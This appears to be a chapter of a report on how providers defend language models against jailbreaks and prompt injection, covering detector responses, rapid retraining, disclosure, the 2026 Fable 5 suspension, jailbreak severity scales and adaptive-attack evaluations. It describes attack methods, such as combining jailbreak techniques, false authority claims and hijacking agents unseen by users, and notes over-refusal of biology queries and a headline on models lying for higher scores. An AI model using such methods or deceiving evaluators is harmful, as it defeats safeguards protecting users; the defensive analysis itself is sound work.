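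Identity checks also let providers set different limits for different users. Under tiered access, most people get a model with strict safeguards on sensitive cyber and biology work, while professionals whom the provider has checked get fewer refusals. OpenAI announced such a programme for life-science institutions with GPT-5 in August 2025. Tiered access suits cybersecurity especially well because attackers and defenders send such similar requests. GTG-1002 claimed to work for security firms, and the model had only the attackers' word for it, but a provider can investigate such a claim before granting access.

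Permission should also be limited to specific targets. A hospital's consent to test its network doesn't give a security tester the right to test a bank's. Software around the model can enforce this limit by allowing connections only to addresses the hospital has listed. Sun and colleagues include such limits among the measures that can still work when a provider can't link identities.

Anthropic reports that fraudsters most often exploited its special routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and it has tightened the checks on all three. A thief can also take over a verified account, and a verified employee can misuse one. Stricter checks also shut out some legitimate users, such as independent researchers without an institution to vouch for them, so a provider that relies on tiers needs a way for these users to qualify.

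## What a provider does after a detector fires

A detector produces a score, and the provider has to decide how to respond. It can refuse the request, cut off the answer partway, pass the request to a weaker model, ask someone to confirm an action, or let the exchange finish and review it later. If an attack got through, the provider also has to repair the detector and decide how urgent the repair is.

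### Choosing a response

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, uses several of these responses. It is the public version of Mythos 5, a model with unusually strong hacking skills that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, with fewer safeguards.

| Response | What an attacker learns | What a harmless user loses | Documented for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | This wording failed | The whole answer | Fable 5, GPT-5 |
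| Stop partway | Roughly where the answer became suspicious | The rest of the answer | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, OpenAI's activation classifiers |
| Use a weaker model | This wording failed, if the service gives notice | Some of the answer's quality | Fable 5 |
| Ask for confirmation | Little, if the attacker is an outside author | Time and attention | ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome, Claude's Chrome extension |
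| Finish and review later | Nothing at the time | Some privacy | Fable 5 |

A refusal is clear, but an attacker who sees one knows to try another wording. If the message names the classifier, the attacker also learns which layer of the defence stopped the request. A vague message would hide this, but a developer whose program has stopped working needs to know why.

If a provider stops an answer partway, the attacker keeps the text that has already arrived. Blocking an agent's tool call before it runs is more effective because it prevents any damage the call would have done. According to Kumari's *Explained*, OpenAI is developing activation classifiers that can interrupt a response and block tool calls. A false alarm can still cause harm, since an agent stopped mid-job may leave a customer's files half converted.

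Fable 5 can pass a flagged request to a less capable model. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) describes this as a setting, with refusal as the alternative, and notes that users see a message when the weaker model takes over. At launch that model was Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

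A weaker answer is usually better than none, so the provider can afford more false alarms. The average loss to harmless users is roughly

L = f × c

where f is the share of harmless requests flagged and c is the share of an answer's value that a flag destroys. Suppose a refusal destroys all of it and a weaker answer a quarter. Passing 8% of harmless requests to the weaker model then costs users as much as refusing 2%. Anthropic made heavy use of this. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it says that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so that people in other fields could have the model sooner. The loss fell mainly on biologists, who were paying for a model they could hardly use in their own work.

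This response works only against harm that the weaker model can't cause. It would be of little use against phishing emails, which almost any model can write.

Anthropic also tried a response that users could not see. Willison (2026) quotes its launch material as saying that Fable 5 would become less effective when someone used it to develop competing frontier models. The methods included changing the prompt and adjusting the model's activations, and Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A hidden response gives an attacker less information, but a harmless user who is wrongly flagged gets bad answers and doesn't know to complain. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Anthropic apologised two days after launch and made these interventions visible. It also describes the earlier switch to Opus 4.8 as silent, which contradicts the text Willison quotes.

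Asking the user for confirmation helps against prompt injection, where the user is the victim and can say no, but not against a jailbreak if the attacker is the one confirming. Kumari relays Microsoft's advice that companies require human approval for an agent's sensitive actions. For that approval to help against jailbreaks, it should come from someone other than the person who made the request.

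Letting the exchange finish gives the attacker no immediate feedback, but it also lets the attack succeed. It suits cases where the evidence is weak or the harm builds up slowly. The provider has to keep the text for later review. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, which it said had hurt its standing with customers. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a replacement that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the newer model with no retention, so later review will be weaker for them.

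### Repair after a new jailbreak

When a provider learns of a jailbreak that its detectors miss, it may have only one example. Blocking that prompt would stop only exact copies, and the provider needs many examples to block the technique.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a language model could generate more examples of an attack from a few successful ones. They gave the defence a few successful examples of each of six known attack strategies, including Crescendo, many-shot jailbreaking and ciphers. A model then summarised each example's strategy and applied it to other harmful requests, producing up to 1,000 variants per strategy. Five defence methods used these variants in different ways.

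| Method | What changes | Result after one example per strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained guard | A guard model trains on the variants and on harmless prompts | Best on both familiar and altered attacks |
| Text patterns | A model writes search patterns that match the attacks | Success cut more than 15-fold on familiar attacks, but much weaker on altered ones |
| Vector classifier | A simple classifier learns from the prompts' vectors | Also much weaker on altered attacks |
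| Examples in context | The guard sees the five most similar attacks with each prompt | Held up better on altered attacks than the patterns did |
| Added instruction | The service appends a protective text to the prompt | Sometimes better on altered attacks than on familiar ones |

The retrained guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as Morse code where the examples had used other ciphers. These are averages over GPT-4o and two small open models, all since replaced. Retraining with all the variants left an average success rate of about 1.3% over both kinds of attack, compared with 12% without any variants. Writing more variants helped more than using a stronger model to write them.

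By contrast, in Tyagi and Heimersheim's later experiments with spam, using ten times as many generated examples made probes worse. The results may differ because Peng and colleagues spread their variants over many harmful requests, so the guard could not succeed by learning one subject.

Retraining can also create new false alarms. Peng and colleagues adjusted the retrained guard's threshold to keep its original refusal rate, and refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. But they took the harmless prompts for both training and testing from WildChat, the collection of real chats, and they acknowledge that this partly explains the small increase.

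A general sample can also hide a serious problem for one group of users. Suppose a provider tests a repaired classifier on 10,000 ordinary conversations, 200 of them about debugging, and the repair adds false alarms to 5% of the debugging conversations. Those 10 extra flags are only 0.1% of the sample, but they mean the classifier will interrupt an additional one in 20 debugging sessions. The test therefore needs a separate set of harmless requests that resemble the attack.

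Rapid repair depends on someone noticing the jailbreak soon, before it does much harm. If an attacker needs 200 answers for a project and gets ten a day, a repair within three days leaves them with at most 30, but it comes too late if they need only one. Peng and colleagues make the same distinction and warn that attackers who know the repair method may design attacks around it.

Anthropic followed similar steps in August 2026 to reduce false alarms from Fable 5's biology classifier. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no detection rate, so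 outsiders can't tell how much the change reduced protection. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

### Bug bounties and disclosure

Providers often learn of jailbreaks from outsiders, sometimes through bug bounties. Anthropic opened a programme for Fable 5's cyber safeguards on HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities. It is also creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

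AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, published in August 2026, argues that developers need to give outside researchers better channels. It cites research by one of its authors that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks it counts as universal in two of four frontier models. If that is right, a provider could receive valid reports of more jailbreaks than it can fix at once. Detectors also can't distinguish researchers' tests from real attacks, so even a careful researcher risks losing an account without an agreed arrangement.

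With many reports, a provider has to decide which to deal with first. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, published a formula for this in *Quantifying the Unruly*:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V and M are the shares of tested vendors and models that the jailbreak affects, R is the share of tested subjects it works on, and F is the average quality of the successful outputs. A jailbreak that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and half the subjects, with outputs of 80% quality, scores 6.45. The formula measures how widely a technique works, but has no term for whether the answers give an attacker anything new. That omission matters because the worst dispute about a jailbreak so far was about this question.

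### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, it received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working at Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

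The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

The government and Anthropic disagreed sharply about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Gold's CNN report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (2026), the government's position was that the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that withdrawing models over a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every company.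 It also said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

After two weeks of further testing, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

Anthropic attributes the disagreement partly to its safety margin. It sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still gets nothing dangerous. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon researchers got responses only to requests within this margin, not to dangerous ones. A government official who saw only that a normally blocked request had succeeded could reasonably have thought that the safeguards had failed.

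The comparison with other models is good evidence that the reported outputs were ordinary. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have found harder vulnerabilities if someone had tried it on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

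Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. On 26 June, the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Engadget, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks proactively.

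By September, Anthropic had changed its policy on part of the disputed behaviour. It lets Fable 5.1 find software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them, and gives this as one reason its cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false alarms. Some of that improvement therefore comes from allowing more behaviour rather than from a more accurate classifier.

### Rating a jailbreak's severity

The software industry rates security flaws on a shared scale, CVSS. Jailbreaks had no equivalent when the government and Anthropic disagreed about Fable 5. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

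The rating adds up scores for four things:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has no quick fix or has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. Private disclosure lowers the rating because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, while a public one gets the maximum score.

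Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before any other tool could would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. The framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft but scores each component from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the two ends of each scale.

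Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak that makes a model write attack software for one brand of office printer. The software is as good as the model could produce without safeguards and better than any existing tool. A novice can use the jailbreak with little effort, but finding it took weeks of very expensive automated search.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | Printer case |
|---|---|---|---|
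| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About what the model could do without safeguards | 3 |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign | 0 |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run a largely automated attack | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 0 |

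Severity and likelihood each score 3 + 0 = 3, for a total of 6 out of 12, which the framework converts to a rating from low to critical. If someone posts the jailbreak online, ease of discovery rises to 3 and the total to 9. If a free tool later offers the same capability, capability gain falls to 0 and the other scores no longer matter, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with zero capability gain can still be harmful, but that ordinary policies and security practices should deal with it.

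Adding up the scores can give very different jailbreaks the same total. A jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain and 0 for everything else ties with one that scores 1 each for capability gain, scope and deployment. The Forum therefore uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, and Anthropic lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's level.

One drawback of a baseline that moves with the industry is that a jailbreak's score can fall while the total danger rises. If one developer releases a model with poor safeguards that can write the printer attack, the same jailbreak in every other model then scores zero, even though more attackers can now carry out the attack. A provider can still use the scale to decide what to repair first, because it measures how much danger one more jailbreak adds. A government may care more about the total danger, which the scale doesn't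 measure.

Neither scale would have settled the argument over Fable 5 by itself. If Anthropic's test results are accurate, the Amazon jailbreak had no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0. If it had given users the capabilities of Mythos, its capability gain would have been at or near the maximum. Raters can also disagree on an established scale, as Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database did over EchoLeak. But a shared scale would have focused the argument on whether other available models could do the same work, which both sides could have tested within days.

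## How defences perform against attackers who adapt

A severity scale rates a jailbreak that someone has already found, but to judge a defence, a provider also needs to know how hard the next one will be to find. Most published tests can't measure this because they replay old attacks, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and keep changing the attack until it works.

### Why old attacks make a defence look better

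Evaluators usually run a fixed list of known attacks against a defence and report the average success rate. But a real attacker needs only the best attack they can find within their time and budget, and that attack may not be on the list.

Suppose a defence fails on one in every 1,000 wordings of a request. A test with 500 old attacks has about a 61% chance of finding no failure, so the defence's developers could honestly report an attack success rate of zero. An attacker who tries 2,000 new wordings has about an 86% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it.

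Old attacks are also unusually easy to stop. Developers often train defences on the same public collections of attacks or similar ones, and providers block prompts that have circulated widely. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that these collections are so small that a defence can overfit to them. They add that defences that keep attack success rates near zero on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

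According to NIST, the US standards agency, attacks that worked on the more robust models in one red-teaming contest were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way around. Attacks collected from older, weaker models are therefore a poor test of a newer, more robust one.

In an adaptive evaluation, the testers know how the defence works and design their attacks against it. Nasr and colleagues evaluated 12 published defences this way and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The 12 included the prompt injection defences spotlighting, PromptGuard, PIGuard, DataSentinel and MELON.

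The defences tested did not include activation probes, monitors that compare requests across sessions or accounts, or designs such as CaMeL that restrict where data can go. The last two may resist adaptive attackers better, because CaMeL's rules don't depend on recognising an attack, and an attacker who fails thousands of times from one account gives an account monitor plenty of evidence. There is less reason to expect this of probes, which are trained classifiers like several of the defences that failed. However, the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a probe and did well against paid red-teamers.

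Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break, so a defence that took a day to break on a cluster of chips would still count as broken. Their result is still strong evidence against claims of near-perfect robustness.

### Four measures of robustness

| Measure | Best suited to | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | Attackers who try once or twice | Careless attempts lower it |
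| Success within k attempts | Attackers who can retry | The choice of k, and how much the attempts differ |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Comparing rounds of red-teaming | The testers' skill and the contest's rules |
| Hours or money to a first universal jailbreak | Long projects that need many answers | The testers' tools, and luck when they find only one |

A system can look strong on one measure and weak on another. In a hypothetical case, each attempt against system A has an independent 2% chance of success. System B resists almost every attempt, but one in 20,000 reveals a universal jailbreak that then works every time.

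| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, before any discovery | 2% | 0.005% |
| At least one success in 15 attempts | 26% | 0.07% |
| Average attempts needed for 100 harmful answers | 5,000 | about 20,100 |
| Average attempts needed for 10,000 harmful answers | 500,000 | about 30,000 |

System B is far better against a casual attacker but worse against one who needs thousands of answers. The two systems perform equally well at about 400 answers.

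Attack success rates from a 2025 contest differ just as widely. Gray Swan, an AI security company, organised the contest with the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models, and more than 62,000 of them (about 3.4%) succeeded. But when the organisers ran a selected set of the contest's attacks, a single query succeeded in 20–60% of cases, depending on the model, and nearly every attack succeeded within ten queries.

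Retrying doesn't explain most of that difference, because ten independent attempts with a 3.4% chance each would succeed at least once only 29% of the time. The selected attacks were much better than the average submission, as a capable adversary's would also be. The models date from early 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, but a developer could still describe the same system as 97% safe or almost completely unsafe, depending on which measure it chose.

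The length of the conversation can also change a ranking. Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations in which the attacker kept revising the request. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate on single messages, 2.19%, but its rate rose to 11.16% in conversations, where at least one other model did better. GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% to 24.68%, while the rates for three Amazon models fell. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its rate in conversations by about 45 percentage points, so a model's name alone isn't enough to identify what someone tested.

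### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tried to compare the security of models from different companies on one scale. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques for *AI Security Leaderboard*, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some can carry a harmful request on their own, for instance within a story. Others add a false claim of authority, change the text's form or send a fixed follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

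The researchers built 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They tried all 1,500 on each model in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they dropped weak attacks in stages.

1. Each attack was tried on eight requests per domain and had to succeed on at least four.
2. The survivors had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests.
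3. Those that remained faced all 72 requests in the domain. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them, or 54.

The table gives the results for the four newest models, tested in June and July 2026. The counts cover attacks that were universal in at least one domain.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
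| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The expert's attacks were universal far more often than random ones against the two weaker models, Grok and Gemini. The share rose from about 6% to 77% for Grok and from about 2% to 46% for Gemini. The expert's gains were mostly in domains where random search had already succeeded, and the expert did not tailor the attacks to any one model.

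The $58 is an average, the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, wrongly describes it as the price of an attack that worked on Grok in every domain. The full report found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini.

Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost an attacker who tests one candidate at a time and stops at the first confirmed success:

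cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

The method then raises the estimate if the successful attacks are near-duplicates, since a model with ten versions of one weakness is harder to break than a model with ten separate weaknesses. For cyberattacks on Grok, this method gives $206, while the simple average in the announcement is $24. Both methods rank the models in the same order.

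For Claude and GPT, the researchers had to estimate a cost without a single success. If a share q of random attacks were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be

(1 − q)^1000

This is 5% when q is about 0.3%. So, with 95% confidence, at most about one random attack in 334 is universal, and an attacker would have to test at least 334 on average to find one.

The $14,200 is less reliable than the finding of no successes. It is the same for an attacker who tests every candidate on 103 requests as for one who drops most candidates after eight, although dropping them early cut the median estimate for Gemini from about $3,300 to $393. If $14,200 is right for the first attacker, and nearly every candidate fails early, the formula gives the second attacker a cost of only about

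$14,200 × 8 / 103 ≈ $1,100

That is about three times Gemini's median and seven times Grok's median of $164. The ranking would therefore stay the same, but the gap would be far smaller than the hundredfold difference FAR.AI reports.

### Why real attackers could do better

FAR.AI's test combined known techniques in new ways, which makes it a harder test than replaying old prompts, but it was not adaptive. The researchers left out methods that revise an attack according to the model's responses, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They also used only one kind of text or media conversion at a time and did not test agents. A finding of no universal jailbreaks therefore puts a lower bound on what attackers can do, because these 1,500 attacks failed but an attacker who learns from each failure might still succeed.

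The automated grader makes the bound lower still. Timm and colleagues compared it with human judgements of 600 responses, and it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 2.3% of the other responses. If those rates applied to every attack, an attack that really worked on 90% of requests would score

0.9 × 0.764 + 0.1 × 0.023 ≈ 69%

and fall short of the 75% bar. To reach it, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests.

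The problem is worst in biology, where the grader missed 20 of 60 real jailbreaks. At that rate, if an attack worked on all 72 biology requests, the grader would count only 48 successes on average, six short of the 54 needed to qualify as universal. Attacks could still reach that bar. Misses probably cluster in certain kinds of answers, and the researchers did find universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. But finding none for Grok 4.5 or Gemini is weak evidence that their biology safeguards are strong.

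Other gaps in the test could make the weaker models look worse than they are. The graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant but not whether it was correct, so some of the counted jailbreaks may have produced useless instructions. FAR.AI cites research suggesting that jailbreaks degrade answers less in more capable models.

All four models now have successors. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions, but that is the company's own assessment.

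### Gray Swan's tracker and the UK tests

The most recent comparison for prompt injection is Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026. iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch, reports the share of cases in which an attacker compromised the agent within 15 attacks.

| Model | Compromised within 15 attacks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
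| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

The figure for Kimi comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Claude models scored close to the two Gemini models. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the tracker's 17 tests, but this doesn't seem to have produced a flattering result for Nemotron, Nvidia's open-weight model.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, the 15 attacks are all different. If they were also independent and equally strong, 94.3% would correspond to a success rate of about 17% per attack, and Argon's 2.3% to about 0.16%. An attacker who sent Argon 150 such attacks would then have about a 21% chance of succeeding at least once. But Argon could also be highly vulnerable in a few situations and safe in the rest, in which case extra attacks would add little. A tracker would be more useful if it gave results for several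 values of k, because a single number can't distinguish these two cases.

A model's resistance to one kind of attack is a poor guide to its resistance to another. In July, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two weakest models on FAR.AI's jailbreak test, but in December, newer Gemini models were the best at resisting injections. Google may have improved its safeguards in between, but a model that reliably ignores injected instructions can also fail to refuse harmful requests from its user.

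The UK AI Security Institute works with developers to test their safeguards against universal jailbreaks. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* defines these as reusable methods for getting accurate, harmful help with a process that takes many exchanges. His team has worked with most of the leading developers, including OpenAI on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The team broke the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, but dedicated engineering had made the attacks significantly harder.

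The institute also helped design a large contest on indirect injection, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the institute's US counterpart. Participants had to hijack an agent and hide this from its user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the results. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), a summary, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that every model failed at least once. This is unsurprising, because even a model that failed once in 10,000 attempts would very likely fail at least once in its share of about 21,000.

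### Why published results are hard to compare

Hong and colleagues found that an attack's success rate depends on the whole test set-up, including the judge and any model that helps write the attacks. Yet none of the earlier benchmarks and toolkits they compared used the same writing model for every attack. They also found that removing a single method from a category of attacks could reverse its apparent advantage over another category.

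The choice of attacks can distort results even if every test is fair. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) extracted attacks from 932 studies and sorted them by target and technique into a grid of 24 cells. Three widely used benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, covered at most six of the cells. HarmBench covered jailbreaks and the other two covered indirect injections, with no overlap. None of the six benchmarks they examined tested attacks that exhaust a service's resources, so a product could pass all six and still be easy to take offline.

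Iyer and colleagues also found that the suffix method GCG appeared under 29 different names. A developer who assembles a test from many papers could therefore count one attack several times and overestimate how varied the test is. A language model did most of the sorting, and a human check of 200 cases agreed with it 92% of the time. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the gaps in coverage are so large that this hardly matters.

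The percentages in developers' own reports are also hard to compare, because they come from different attacks on different products. VentureBeat summarised what four companies had published about prompt injection by mid-2026. Anthropic used an external benchmark, an automated attack tool and an internal test with 129 browser environments. OpenAI used an internal test of its connectors, and Meta had no equivalent document for a closed model.

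Missing false-alarm figures are perhaps the most serious problem, because a defence that refuses every request also blocks every attack. Anthropic's first classifier prototype, which refused 44% of ordinary traffic, would probably have done very well on a leaderboard that ignored refusals. FAR.AI's ranking doesn't include a false-alarm rate. When FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 in July, Anthropic had not yet relaxed the safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions, so the model's perfect score in biology came at least partly from safeguards that also blocked biologists' legitimate questions. Gray Swan measured refusals of harmless requests in its 2025 contest, so a public comparison can include them.

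### What a higher attack cost is worth

Some researchers conclude from these results that robust safeguards are out of reach. Human testers have broken every system in the large contests, the UK institute has broken every frontier model it tested, and most published defences fail when someone designs an attack for them. Testing can't prove that the next attack will fail, so a classifier can't give a guarantee to a provider that needs one, for example because one successful attack could cause a catastrophe.

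But most attackers don't have the skill or patience of the people who broke these systems. Nasr and colleagues themselves describe detectors as useful against unsophisticated attackers, who seem to be common judging by the logs that Cisco Talos analysed. The difference between 385 successful attacks out of 500 and none is large, even if its price is uncertain. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered defences, so the difference also reflects developers' choices.

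The high cost of finding a jailbreak protects a model more if the provider blocks each one quickly. Suppose each jailbreak costs $14,200 to find and the provider blocks it after a week. An attacker who wants access for a year would pay about $740,000. If the provider never notices, the attacker pays once, and anyone they share the jailbreak with pays nothing. A state could afford either sum, but many criminals could not.

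The effort an attack takes also depends on other companies' safeguards. FAR.AI points out that an attacker who can get the same help from several models only has to break the least protected one. Strong safeguards on one model therefore prevent only the harm that less protected models can't cause. This is a good argument for a common minimum standard, and it means that a developer with weak safeguards makes other developers' safeguards less effective.

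Making attacks harder works less well against prompt injection, because an attacker can send the same malicious email to any number of people and may profit from a single success. If Argon's 2.3% carried over to real email, an attacker who sent 15 messages to each of 10,000 users would compromise about 230 of them. This risk strengthens the case for containment when an agent can reach private data or make payments.
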